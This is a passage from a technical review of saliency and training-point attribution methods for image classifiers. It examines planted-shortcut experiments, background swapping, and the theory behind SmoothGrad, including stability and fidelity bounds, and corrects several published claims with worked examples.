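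Bacha and George describe this experiment as masking training images and retraining, but it used only one training step, which is not retraining. The masked images also came from the held-out pool, so the network had never trained on them. The test therefore shows which pixels of a new image would help in the next step of training, not which pixels of the old images shaped the network. Because the comparison included no unsmoothed map, it provides no evidence that smoothing improved anything.

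### A red square that the test image lacks

Bacha and George fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 to tell sheep from cows, after adding a red square to the bottom right corner of the training photographs of sheep. The test photographs had no squares, and the network often mistook the sheep in them for cows. For one of these mistakes, a heatmap made with Grad-CAM, which weights the activations of a late layer by their gradients, highlighted the sheep. The training image with the highest cosine similarity was a sheep with a red square, and its heatmap highlighted the square.

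They explain that methods analysing only the test image cannot reveal the red square, because the square is missing from that image. A saliency map assigns brightness to the pixels of one image, so it can at most mark the corner where the square would have been.

Training-point maps have the same limitation, even for a training photograph with a square. Each map is $\alpha_{ic}\, J(x)^\top f_i$. Suppose one of the network's features is a ReLU that detects the square. This feature is large in $f_i$, but it is switched off in the clean test image, so its row of the Jacobian $J(x)$ is zero. The feature therefore adds nothing to the map, however strongly the training photograph activated it.

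Drawing the representer value on the *training* image instead doesn't solve the problem. That map is $\alpha_{ic}\, J(x_i)^\top f(x)$. The Jacobian now responds to the square, but the test image's feature vector is zero in the entry for the square.

The cosine map avoids this through its second term, $-S\,\hat g_i$. In a simple example, a test sheep has features $(1, 0)$, for animal and square, and a training sheep has features $(1, 1)$. Each feature depends on one pixel with a slope of 1, and the map uses only the last layer's gradients. These are proportional to the feature vector, so the cosine is 0.71 and its derivative with respect to the training image's two pixels is $(0.35, -0.35)$. The square has a *negative* value because it makes the training image less like the test image. If the map shows only absolute values, the square is as bright as the animal.

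This is helpful in the sheep experiment, where the network failed because the test sheep had no square. But the same formula could also highlight a harmless difference, such as a fence that appears only in the training photograph. A bright region in one of these maps may therefore mark something that the two images don't share, and keeping the sign in the map would help to distinguish it from something they do share.

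Nolting and colleagues also found that their heatmaps for one test image of a gorilla often looked nearly the same whichever training image they used, because the training images' feature vectors pointed in similar directions. They warn that such heatmaps are not independent evidence from each training image.

A map on a test image can still give a hint about a missing feature. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, describes a network trained to tell cats from automobiles. Every automobile image in the training set had a small white marker in the top left corner. On test images with the marker, the brightest point fell on it in 96% of saliency maps and 100% of Grad-CAM heatmaps. On test images without it, the brightest point fell in that corner in 56% and 92%, respectively. This can be correct behaviour, because an empty corner is good evidence for a cat. So Grad-CAM doesn't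 always miss a shortcut that is absent, and the sheep heatmap is only one example. But someone who saw a bright patch over empty sky would have to guess what feature the network had learned to detect there, whereas the training image shows the marker.

### Does brightness track reliance?

A useful map should reflect how heavily a network depends on a shortcut. Bacha and George varied this dependence by adding a coloured patch to different fractions of the dog images in CIFAR-10 training data. For each of 17 fractions, from 0% to 100%, they trained a small network from scratch on dogs, ships and automobiles, then tested it on ships with the patch. As the fraction rose, the networks increasingly mistook these ships for dogs. They still recognised unpatched dogs until nearly every training dog had the patch.

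For five patched ships at each fraction, they drew maps on the ten training images whose loss gradients most opposed the ship's. The share of the brightest 10% of pixels that fell inside the patch rose with the patch fraction. The networks' growing reliance on the patch could explain this rise, but so could an increase in the number of chosen images that carry the patch. A map can't highlight a patch that its training image lacks. As more dogs carry the patch, more of the ten chosen images probably do too, so the average share could rise even if the map of each patched image stayed the same. Averaging over the patched images alone would distinguish between these explanations. The test ships also had the patch, so the series doesn't test the method's main advantage, which concerns shortcuts missing from the test image.

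Other experiments suggest that a feature's brightness in a saliency map and the network's reliance on that feature can grow at very different rates. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) planted a watermark in varying shares of zebra images and trained networks to tell zebras from horses. It then ranked 12 image segments, including the watermark, by their average attribution from layer-wise relevance propagation. With 25% of the images watermarked, the watermark had an average rank of about 2.3, although its effect on accuracy was only 3.6%. With further watermarking, the effect grew to 50%, meaning that the network used nothing else, but the rank only improved to 1.5.

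The paper presents this as an advantage, since the maps reveal a shortcut before it shows up in accuracy. Early detection is valuable for rare shortcuts such as the watermark that other researchers found in about a fifth of the horse photographs in Pascal VOC. But it also means the brightness of a watermark in a map doesn't indicate how much harm the shortcut does.

*Hide and Seek* (2026) plants a coloured block, with one colour per class, at 11 rates from 0% to 100%, and trains a separate classifier at each rate. It then correlates the average size of the attributions to real concepts with the gap in accuracy that the shortcut creates. This is better than looking at the maps alone, but two curves that both move steadily can correlate highly even if one levels off early, as the watermark's rank did. Plotting the two curves together would help show this.

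A planted patch may also light up because it is conspicuous. *Feature salience* (2026) tested this by training networks on images with a watermark associated with one class, a watermark balanced between the classes, or no watermark. It applied five attribution methods, including integrated gradients, and two baselines that ignore the network entirely. It concludes that a feature's visual salience drives the explanations, rather than how informative it is for the task. If that also holds for training feature attribution, some of the brightness in the sheep and dog experiments comes from the patches being bright squares with sharp edges. A balanced condition, with the red square on half of the sheep and half of the cows, would measure how much.

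A patch in a fixed corner is also an easy target. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) notes that methods that combine maps over a dataset assume the shortcut always appears in the same place. Its method intervenes on regions inside a trained network and checks whether performance changes. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) criticizes most analyses for examining images one at a time, without a statistical test across the dataset. It divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by attribution, and uses permutation tests to check whether the rankings of different models differ by more than chance. Neither the sheep experiment nor the zebra and moose maps include such a test.

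A method that works on everyday photographs may not work on other images. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) compared methods including SmoothGrad on brain scans. It reports systematic failures of common tools and argues for validating methods separately in each field.

### Can representer values find the planted images?

The ranking has to put the right training images first before anyone draws a map. Yolcu and colleagues tested this by making the same alteration to some training images of one class. They then altered test images from the other classes and kept those the network now assigned to that class. For each of these misclassified images, the top-ranked training image should be one of the altered ones.

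| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Representer values | 1.000 | 0.597 |
| Gradient similarity, all layers (approximated for CIFAR-10) | 0.977 | 0.500 |
| DualView | 0.758 | 0.430 |
| Influence functions, last layer | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Random choice | 0.030 | 0.030 |

Representer values did best on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, the alteration mostly failed to affect the network, leaving only 72 usable test images. The random baseline is also too easy to beat. The altered images made up 3% of the training set and came from a class with about 10% of it, so picking images from that class at random would score about 0.30. Representer values scored roughly twice that on CIFAR-10.

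The perfect score on MNIST is less impressive than it looks. Sui and colleagues found that representer rankings hardly vary between test images with the same predicted class, and every test image here had the same predicted class. A single training image could therefore top every list, which would make the score 1.000 if that image was altered and 0.000 if it wasn't. Counting how many different training images came first would show how much independent evidence there is.

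In the same experiments, the ranking of the methods reversed when the planted defect was wrong labels. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, representer values scored 0.499 and 0.532 at finding the mislabelled images, while influence functions scored 0.991 and 0.907. So a method's success with one kind of defect doesn't predict its success with another.

### When the signal moves around

Planted features can also show when an ordinary input gradient marks the wrong place. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) introduced BlockMNIST, a dataset in which every image has two blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten digit, which determines the label, and the other contains a "null" pattern with no information about the label. The digit's position varies between the top and bottom blocks.

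The input gradients of both a ResNet-18 and a simpler fully connected network consistently highlighted the null block as well as the digit. The appearance of the null pattern can't be the cause, because the gradients favoured the digit in a control dataset where the digit was always at the top. Shah and colleagues call the effect feature leakage, in which the gradient also marks places where *other* images have their digits. They measured it as the fraction of the highest-valued pixels that fall in the null block.

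A linear classifier shows why this can happen. Its gradient is the same for every image. If digits can appear in either block, the weights must cover both, so the gradient marks both blocks in every test image.

In this simple case, dividing the gradient among training points explains the leak. The features are the pixels, so the Jacobian is the identity matrix and each training-point map is the training image multiplied by its weight. Training images with the digit at the top supply the digit shapes in the top half of the gradient, and the others supply those in the bottom half. If a test image has its digit at the bottom, one can trace the misleading brightness at the top to the training images with the digit at the top. The shared Jacobian makes the division less clean in a deep network, but BlockMNIST would be a good first test of whether training-point maps work in deep networks.

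Leakage is another possible explanation when saliency maps highlight the background of animal photographs. Zebras appear in different positions across photographs, so a map that highlights the grass to the left of a test zebra may mean that the network uses grass, or that a zebra stood in that position in many training photographs.

### Replacing the background

Swapping backgrounds tests directly whether a classifier uses them. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues did this in *Noise or Signal* (2020) with ImageNet-9, a set of photographs whose foregrounds and backgrounds they could separate. They first showed that classifiers can predict the label from backgrounds alone. This shows that backgrounds contain information about the label, but a classifier might not use it when an object is visible.

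The background gap measures how much a model actually relies on the background. It is the difference in the model's accuracy between two versions of a set of images, both made by pasting each object onto a background from another image. In one version, the background comes from an image of the same class. In the other, it is random, so it has no information about the label. Both versions contain cut edges and other traces of editing, so the effects of editing mostly cancel out. A comparison with the original photographs would have mixed those effects with the effect of the background.

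Researchers who remove the background altogether must choose what to replace it with. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026), which studies how recognition depends on the relation between objects and their surroundings, uses plain black, plain white and a random texture as neutral control backgrounds. Comparing them can show whether a result depends on the replacement.

A background can predict the label even when nobody planted it. When Nolting and colleagues extended their study to polar bears, two of the zoos had only females, so a classifier could have predicted a bear's sex from its enclosure. They also tested the classifier on zoos absent from its training data. It separated the sexes perfectly, but the test included only two bears, so they treat the result as preliminary.

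An intervention could also test the claim by Yeh and colleagues that some training photographs cause a network to rely on scenery. One would select several hundred photographs whose training-point maps put the most weight on test backgrounds, paste their animals onto random backgrounds, and retrain the network. One would then do the same with randomly chosen photographs of the same classes. If the maps identify the photographs responsible, the background gap should shrink more after changing the selected photographs than after changing the random ones. Both retrainings would need to be repeated, because the gap may also vary between training runs.

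## What noise averaging computes, and what can be proved about it

Yeh and colleagues drew their zebra and moose maps with SmoothGrad, so the maps divide an averaged gradient, which can differ from the network's gradient at the photograph. The averaged gradient is the exact gradient of a function other than the network's logit. Identifying that function shows what smoothed training-point maps add up to, and several groups have used it to prove results about the stability of smoothed maps.

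### The gradient of a smoothed logit

Let the smoothed logit be the average score over noisy copies of the image:

$$\tilde s_c(x) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[s_c(x+z)\big], \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Moving the image moves every noisy copy by the same amount, so the derivative of the average is the average of the derivatives:

$$\nabla \tilde s_c(x) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\nabla s_c(x+z)\big].$$

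SmoothGrad estimates the right side. The identity also holds for ReLU networks, because their logits are continuous and have a gradient almost everywhere.

A single ReLU, $\max(0, x)$, shows the effect. Its gradient is 0 at $x = -0.1$ and 1 at $x = 0.1$. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the smoothed gradient is the probability that a noisy copy of the input activates the unit, which is 0.42 at $x = -0.1$ and 0.58 at $x = 0.1$. The smoothed function is a ReLU with a rounded corner, and 0.42 is its correct slope at $x = -0.1$, but the original ReLU is flat there.

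Unlike the networks that Mehrpanah and colleagues trained with rounded ReLUs, a network explained with SmoothGrad goes on making predictions with its sharp corners.

A result called Stein's lemma gives the same average without any gradients of the network:

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\nabla s_c(x+z)\big] = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\, \mathbb{E}_z\big[z\, s_c(x+z)\big].$$

This follows from writing the smoothed logit as an integral of $s_c(y)$ times the Gaussian density centred at $x$. Only the density depends on $x$, and its derivative is the density times $(y - x)/\sigma^2 = z/\sigma^2$. A pixel therefore has a high value if the noisy copies in which it is brighter tend to score higher.

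This form needs far more samples. For a linear classifier, one gradient gives the exact answer. The estimate from function values has a typical error of $\sqrt{(d+1)/n}$ times the gradient's length, for $d$ pixel values and $n$ copies, even with $s_c(x)$ subtracted from each score to reduce the noise. With 150,000 pixel values and 50 copies, the error is about 55 times as long as the gradient. The lemma is more useful in proofs, because it shows that the smoothed gradient depends only on the network's outputs.

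### Smoothed maps for single training images

In the representer sum of Yeh and colleagues, neither the weight $\alpha_{ic}$ nor the training feature vector $f_i$ depends on the test image. Noise in the test image therefore changes only the Jacobian, and

$$\nabla \tilde s_c(x) = \sum_i \alpha_{ic}\, \bar J(x)^\top f_i, \qquad \bar J(x) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[J(x+z)\big].$$

The general property behind this is that SmoothGrad of a weighted sum of functions is the same weighted sum of their SmoothGrad maps, which Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) prove in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*.

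The division is also exact for any finite number of noisy copies, as long as all the maps use the same copies. If the maps use separate draws, the combined sampling error can be large relative to the total when large values cancel. Suppose two maps have values of 10 and −9 at some pixel, each with an independent sampling error of 5%. The combined error is about 0.67, while the true total is 1.

Smoothing does not change how training images share the credit for any one feature. In the earlier example with images A, B and C, suppose the background feature is active in only half of the noisy copies. B's value on the background pixel then falls from 0.6 to 0.3, C's rises from −0.4 to −0.2, and the total falls from 0.2 to 0.1. Smoothing halves every image's credit for that feature, so B's contribution is still 1.5 times the size of C's.

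Smoothing can also reveal a feature detector that is off for the test image, such as one for a red square that appears only in the training images. If the detector's input is linear in the pixels and the image is one noise level $\sigma$ from the boundary where the detector switches on, about 16% of the noisy copies activate it. At a distance of $3\sigma$, only about 0.1% do. A smoothed map may therefore contain a trace of the missing square, though probably a faint one.

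The shares add up only if they keep their signs and all use the same scale. The table shows the effect of some common plotting steps on the unsmoothed background values of A, B and C.

| Operation | A | B | C | Sum | Same operation on the full gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Absolute value | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Square | 0 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
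| Clip at ±0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Divide each map by its largest value | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.15 |

Taking absolute values before averaging also means that the result no longer estimates the gradient of a noise-smoothed model, as the signed average does. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, defines SmoothGrad with absolute values but still describes it as an estimate of that gradient. For the function $|x|$ at $x = 0$, half of the noisy copies have a slope of −1 and half have a slope of 1. The signed average is 0, which is the smoothed function's slope at that point, but the average absolute slope is 1.

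### The ranking stays unsmoothed

Yeh and colleagues chose which maps to draw by representer value, $\alpha_{ic}\, f_i^\top f(x)$, computed from the features of the clean test image. Smoothing the maps afterwards does not make this choice more stable.

The two-pixel network from the first section shows how much this can matter. At the image $(0.52, 0.50)$ its features are 0.54 and 0.02, and their averages over noisy copies with $\sigma = 0.1$ are about 0.54 and 0.067. Take two training images with equal weights, P with features $(1, 0)$ and Q with features $(0, 10)$. On the clean image, P's representer value is 0.54 and Q's is 0.20, in units of the common weight. With the averaged features, the values are 0.54 and 0.67, so Q ranks above P. Averaging $f(x+z)$ over the same noisy copies would give a ranking that matches the smoothed maps, and it requires no extra backward passes.

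Smoothing also fixes a problem with Bell's path maps, which follow all the parameters through training but miss the jumps that ReLUs cause in the input gradient. The path shares of the *logit* don't have this problem. If $S_i(x)$ is training image $i$'s share of the logit, Stein's lemma gives the smoothed map $\mathbb{E}_z[z\, S_i(x+z)]/\sigma^2$. These maps and the smoothed gradient of the starting network add up to the final smoothed gradient. However, estimating the maps from function values produces large sampling error.

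All of this applies to noise added to the test image. Bacha and George add noise to the training image instead, so their average describes the similarity between the test image and noisy versions of the training image. The network is not retrained, so the average does not show what the network would have learned from those noisy versions.

### Sampling error and smoothing bias

A SmoothGrad map differs from the raw gradient for two reasons. The average over $n$ copies differs by chance from the true average, and the true average differs from the gradient at the image. The table shows these two differences separately for the ReLU at $x = 0.1$, where the raw gradient is 1.

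| Noise level σ | True average | Bias | Sampling error, 50 copies | Sampling error, 5,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.977 | −0.023 | 0.021 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 0.841 | −0.159 | 0.052 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 0.579 | −0.421 | 0.070 | 0.007 |

The sampling error falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$ in the number of copies $n$, so averaging a hundred times as many copies reduces it by a factor of ten but leaves the bias unchanged. A map that stops changing as one adds copies has converged to the gradient of the smoothed logit, which may still be far from the network's gradient.

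Agarwal and colleagues give a bound on the number of copies. If no gradient is longer than $G$, the map is within $\epsilon$ of its true average with probability at least $1 - \delta$ once

$$n \ge C \left(\frac{G}{\epsilon}\right)^2 \ln\frac{d}{\delta},$$

where $C$ is an unspecified constant. The number of inputs $d$ has little effect. For $\delta = 0.05$, going from 15 inputs to 150,000 raises the bound by a factor of 2.6 if $G$ stays the same.

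*Approaching Backpropagation Accuracy with Weight Perturbation on MNIST* (2026) uses the same identity to train networks by adding noise to their weights. The paper notes that extra samples remove variance but not smoothing bias, and that the bias is of order $\sigma^2$ for sufficiently smooth functions. The ReLU is not smooth enough for this. In the table, doubling the noise level from 0.05 to 0.1 makes the bias seven times as large, while raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 less than triples the bias. The bias stays small until the noise reaches the ReLU's corner, then grows quickly.

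### A series of higher derivatives

Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, expanded SmoothGrad with Taylor's theorem. If $M_c$ is the raw gradient map, the expansion begins

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[M_c(x+z)\big] = M_c(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2} \sum_j \frac{\partial^2 M_c}{\partial x_j^2}(x) + \dots,$$

and continues with higher derivatives multiplied by higher powers of $\sigma$. They found no single term that corresponds to smoothing, and concluded that SmoothGrad does not make the gradient smooth.

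This conclusion is mistaken, because the series as a whole is the smoothing. The term in $\sigma^2$ raises the gradient where it is lower than at nearby images and lowers it where it is higher, much as heat spreads from warm places to cool ones. If the gradient is a wave, $\sin(\omega x)$, the full series adds up to

$$e^{-\sigma^2 \omega^2 / 2} \sin(\omega x),$$

the same wave with a smaller height.

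They also studied VarGrad, which *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) defines as the variance, rather than the mean, of the gradients over noisy copies of the image. They call VarGrad independent of the gradient. This is true in the sense that adding a linear function to the score shifts every gradient by the same constant, which leaves the variance unchanged. A linear classifier therefore has a blank VarGrad map, whatever its weights. But VarGrad does depend on how the gradient varies across inputs near the image.

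The expansion requires the score to have many continuous derivatives, but the score of a ReLU network doesn't. Seo and colleagues defend this assumption by citing proofs that networks can approximate smooth functions, but two functions can have nearly equal values and very different derivatives. For the ReLU at $x = 0.1$, every correction term is zero, yet the bias at $\sigma = 0.5$ is −0.42. Seo and colleagues also note that computing the series for a real network is intractable, so they could not test it.

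### Fast and slow changes in the score

*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) bases its spectral analysis on the wave example, treating the score as a sum of waves. Frequency here means how quickly the score rises and falls as a pixel's value changes, not how fine the detail in the picture is.

Differentiating a wave multiplies its height by its frequency $\omega$, so the raw gradient emphasises fast changes. Noise averaging multiplies the height by $e^{-\sigma^2\omega^2/2}$, which suppresses them. The product of these two factors is largest at $\omega = 1/\sigma$, so each noise level emphasises a different band of frequencies.

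Suppose the score depends on a slow pixel and a fast pixel as $\sin(u_1) + 0.2 \sin(10\, u_2)$, where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the changes in the two pixels from their current values. The raw gradient is 1 for the slow pixel and 2 for the fast one.

| Noise level | Average gradient: slow, fast | Average squared gradient: slow, fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 2 | 1, 4 |
| 0.1 | 1.00, 1.21 | 0.99, 2.27 |
| 0.2 | 0.98, 0.27 | 0.96, 2.00 |

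The fast pixel is more important at a noise level of 0.1 and much less important at 0.2. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, both levels are within the range Smilkov and colleagues recommend. Each map is correct for its own smoothed function.

Mehrpanah and colleagues prefer to average squared gradients, which can't cancel. A signed average misses any response that is symmetric around the image, such as a score that rises whether a pixel gets brighter or darker. However, the average square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so squaring before averaging retains much of the fluctuation that SmoothGrad is supposed to remove. In the table, the fast pixel keeps half of its squared value even though its average gradient nearly vanishes.

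The paper's formula for squared gradients does not fit this example. In the notation used here, it multiplies a wave's squared gradient by $e^{-2\sigma^2\omega^2}$, which is about 0.0003 for the fast pixel at a noise level of 0.2. The averaged squared gradient actually falls only from 4 to 2. The paper's claim that squared maps at different noise levels can contradict each other still holds, since wider noise reaches parts of the function with different slopes. But the error weakens the theoretical case for the paper's two remedies, which are choosing the noise level whose frequency band best matches the classifier and averaging squared maps over many noise levels.

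In the follow-up work with rounded ReLUs, Mehrpanah and colleagues define an explanation gap as the squared distance between the gradients of the original and smoothed functions, summed over the data. They estimate this gap from how much smoothing changes a map's average spatial frequency, or fineness of grain. SmoothGrad lowered this frequency by 27% for a small convolutional network with ordinary ReLUs, but by only about 3% for the same kind of network with rounded ReLUs, because there was little grain left to remove. The drop was 6% for an ImageNet ResNet-50 and less than 1% for a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

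This estimate measures how fine-grained a map is, but not where its bright spots are. Moving every bright spot from a dog's head to its tail could leave the frequency unchanged, so a small value does not show that the smoothed map marks the same pixels as the raw one.

### A straight line through noisy copies

Agarwal and colleagues also connect SmoothGrad to LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the original model's outputs on variations of the input. They analyse a version called C-LIME, which adds Gaussian noise to the input and fits a linear model by least squares. When the noise is independent across pixels, each pixel's slope is the covariance between the score and that pixel, divided by the noise variance. By Stein's lemma, this ratio equals the average gradient over the noise, which is what SmoothGrad estimates.

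With unlimited samples, SmoothGrad and C-LIME therefore give the same map. For the ReLU at $x = 0.1$ with $\sigma = 0.5$, the best straight line through the noisy outputs has a slope of 0.58. A SmoothGrad map can usefully be read as the best linear summary of the score over a cloud of noisy images. That summary explains the prediction for the clean photograph only if the network responds to the noisy images much as it does to the clean one.

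The equivalence doesn't extend to standard LIME, which also weights samples by distance, converts continuous features into categories, and can limit how many features the explanation uses. It also doesn't hold for small samples. A least-squares fit to 150,000 pixel values needs at least 150,001 noisy copies to have a unique solution, but SmoothGrad usually uses about 50. In experiments on tabular data with 2 to 15 features, the two methods nearly agreed after about 100 samples.

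### Resistance to small changes in the image

Smoothing limits how quickly a map can change as the image changes. Agarwal and colleagues state that if no gradient is longer than $G$, moving the image by a distance $h$ changes the smoothed gradient by at most $Gh/(2\sigma)$. This bound is too small when gradients can change sign. The function $|x|$ has slopes of −1 and 1, so $G = 1$, but its smoothed gradient changes at a rate of $0.80/\sigma$ near zero, which exceeds the $0.5/\sigma$ that the bound allows. Ye and Farnia correctly prove a bound of $Gh/\sigma$.

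Even the correct bound is informative only for tiny changes to a photograph. Two gradients of length at most $G$ cannot differ by more than $2G$, so the bound adds nothing once the distance $h$ between the inputs reaches $2\sigma$. With $\sigma = 0.15$ and 150,000 pixel values, changing every value by 0.0008, about a fifth of one brightness step in an 8-bit image, is enough to reach that distance.

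Agarwal and colleagues compared each data point's map with those of ten close neighbours and found that the maps settled with fewer samples at lower noise levels. These experiments don't confirm that more noise makes maps more robust. The networks were small and used smooth activation functions, so nearby gradients probably varied little to begin with.

### Ye and Farnia's stability bound

In Ye and Farnia's definition of stability, the error of one network's map $M_S(x)$, after training on a set $S$, is its distance from a reference map $\overline{M}(x)$, the average over all training sets of a given size and all the randomness of training:

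$$\ell(S, x) = \lVert M_S(x) - \overline{M}(x) \rVert.$$

The stability error is the largest possible change in the expected error:

$$\epsilon_{\text{stab}} = \sup_{S,\, S',\, x}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(S, x) - \ell(S', x)\big],$$

where $S$ and $S'$ differ in one example and the expectation is over the randomness of training.

The proof follows two training runs that make the same random choices. The runs are identical until one of them draws the example that differs. After that, each step can widen the gap between their parameters by a limited factor, and the gap between the parameters limits the gap between the maps. With $N$ training examples, $T$ steps and a step size of at most $c/t$ at step $t$, the bound is

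$$\epsilon_{\text{stab}} \le \frac{1+\beta c}{N-1}\, (2cLK)^{\frac{1}{\beta c+1}}\, (TM)^{\frac{\beta c}{\beta c+1}}.$$

Here $L$ is the steepest slope of the training loss with respect to the parameters, and $\beta$ limits how quickly the slope changes. $K$ limits how quickly the map changes with the parameters, and $M$ is the largest possible map error.

Smoothing affects only $K$. For a raw gradient, $K$ depends on how fast the network's slopes change with its parameters. By Stein's lemma, a smoothed gradient depends only on the network's outputs, and its $K$ is proportional to $1/\sigma$. The bound for SmoothGrad is therefore the raw bound multiplied by

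$$\left(\frac{a}{\sigma}\right)^{\frac{1}{\beta c+1}},$$

where $a$ is a constant set by the sizes of the weight matrices.

Ye and Farnia's introduction describes the improvement as a factor of $1/\sigma$, which leaves out the exponent. Doubling the noise level multiplies the bound by 0.71 if $\beta c = 1$ and by 0.93 if $\beta c = 9$, whereas a factor of $1/\sigma$ would multiply it by 0.5.

They also describe the factor as smaller than 1, which is true only if $\sigma > a$. In a network of $k$ layers whose weight matrices all have norm 1, $a$ is $1/(k-1)$. With two layers, the noise level must exceed 1, the full range of a pixel scaled from 0 to 1. With ten layers, it must exceed only 0.11, but the exponent is tiny. For $c = 0.1$ and image vectors of length at most 1, Ye and Farnia's worst-case value for $\beta$ is 3,100, so the exponent is 1/311. A noise level of 0.15 then lowers the bound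 by 0.1%. Real image vectors are much longer, which makes the worst-case exponent even smaller. The true $\beta$ of a trained network may be far below the worst case, and smoothing would then lower the bound more.

### The fidelity bound

Ye and Farnia also prove that the fidelity error, the expected distance between a network's smoothed and raw maps in the worst case, is at most

$$\Lambda\, \sigma \sqrt{m},$$

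where $m$ is the number of pixel values and $\Lambda$ depends on the weight matrices. The $\sqrt m$ comes from the length of the noise, which averages at most $\sigma\sqrt{m}$, and $\Lambda$ limits how fast the gradient can change over that distance.

For photographs, this bound is loose. With $\sigma = 0.15$ and $m = 150{,}000$ pixel values, $\sigma\sqrt m$ is 58. In the ten-layer network $\Lambda$ is 9, so the bound is about 520. But no gradient of that network is longer than 1, so the distance between its raw and smoothed maps can't exceed 2.

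The bound also requires smooth activation functions, so it fails for ReLUs. At any noise level above zero, some points are so close to a ReLU's corner that the smoothed gradient is near 0.5 while the raw gradient is 0 or 1. The worst-case fidelity error of a single ReLU therefore stays at 0.5 as $\sigma$ shrinks, although such points become rarer.

### What the theorems leave open

Both bounds are upper limits, so the map with the lower bound could still be the less stable one. The bounds also assume conditions that differ from ordinary practice. The stability theorem for SmoothGrad requires rescaling the noisy images so that their norm never exceeds a fixed limit, and both stability bounds assume a step size that shrinks as $1/t$. In their ImageNet experiments, Ye and Farnia instead cut the step size by a factor of ten every 30 passes through the data.

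Requiring smooth activation functions may understate the benefit of averaging. In a ReLU network, a tiny change in the parameters can switch a unit on or off and make the raw gradient jump, so $K$ has no finite value. The smoothed gradient has no such jumps, and its $K$ stays finite. Ye and Farnia also analyse training that averages the loss over noise in the parameters, which keeps $\beta$ finite too. With this training, their argument for smoothed maps appears to work for ReLU networks, while the argument for raw maps does not.

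Stability error is also narrower than the everyday meaning of a stable map. It compares distances from the reference map, so two maps that differ from the reference by the same amount in opposite directions add nothing to the error, even though they differ from each other. The proof does limit the distance between the maps themselves, but only for two runs that start from the same initialization, make the same random choices, and differ in one training example.

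Smoothing may also bring maps closer together merely by making them fainter. If a network's scores always stay between $-B$ and $B$, Stein's lemma implies that the smoothed gradient is no longer than $B/\sigma$, so enough noise makes every map nearly blank. Suppose two networks give the maps $(3, 1)$ and $(1, 3)$, which are 2.8 apart. If smoothing divided both by ten, the distance would fall to 0.28, but the maps would still rank the two pixels in opposite orders. Dividing each map by its length before comparing them would remove this effect.

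## What repeated training shows about stability

The stability bounds limit how much a map can change when the training data change, but measuring the actual change requires an experiment. Researchers usually train two or more networks that differ in one respect, such as their training images, random starting weights, training recipe or architecture, and then compare the networks' maps for the same test image.

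Ye and Farnia's theorem concerns a change to a single training example. Testing it directly would mean training a new network for every altered example, which they considered too computationally demanding. They instead trained pairs of networks on disjoint random subsets of the same dataset, a much larger change. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the distance between the two networks' maps fell steadily as the noise level rose, while the distance between each smoothed map and the raw one grew. This agrees with the theory, but part of the fall may occur only because smoothed maps are fainter. Two other measures, SSIM and top-k overlap, help to distinguish agreement between the maps from this fading.

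### Measuring how alike two maps are

SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares two pictures $a$ and $b$ one small window at a time. In each window it computes

$$\frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + c_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + c_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+c_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+c_2)},$$

where $\mu$ is the average brightness, $\sigma^2$ the variance and $\sigma_{ab}$ the covariance between the pictures. The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero. The final score is the average over all windows, and identical pictures score 1.

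SSIM's constants affect saliency maps more than photographs because large parts of a saliency map are nearly black. When brightness runs from 0 to 1, $c_2$ is usually 0.0009. Two patches with equal average brightness and uncorrelated pixel values then have an SSIM of 0.04 if each patch has a standard deviation of 0.1, but 0.82 if it is 0.01. Two mostly dark maps can therefore have a high SSIM even when their patterns are unrelated.

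Top-k overlap compares the positions of the $k$ brightest pixels in each map and ignores how bright those pixels are. It is the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Ye and Farnia used $k = 500$, about 1% of an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Two random sets of that size would share about 5 pixels, an overlap of 0.005. If the brightest pixels of both maps fell at random within the same twentieth of the image, the sets would share about 100, an overlap of 0.11.

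### Other training images, recipes and architectures

For their main comparison, Ye and Farnia trained two ResNet-50 networks on disjoint sets of 500,000 ImageNet photographs. They smoothed the gradients using 100 noisy copies of each image, with noise at 15% of the pixel range, and averaged the scores over 512 test images. They also compared pretrained networks from the TorchVision software library, including two ResNet-50s with different training recipes, the vision transformer Swin-T and a newer convolutional network, ConvNeXt-T. The table gives the results for input gradients before and after smoothing.

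| What differs | Networks | SSIM | Top-500 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | Two ResNet-50s | 0.163 → 0.227 | 0.061 → 0.122 |
| Recipe | Two ResNet-50s | 0.150 → 0.179 | 0.050 → 0.092 |
| Architecture | ResNet-34, ResNet-50 | 0.141 → 0.180 | 0.053 → 0.112 |
| Architecture | ResNet-50, Swin-T | 0.095 → 0.140 | 0.025 → 0.068 |
| Architecture | ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-T | 0.102 → 0.167 | 0.035 → 0.079 |
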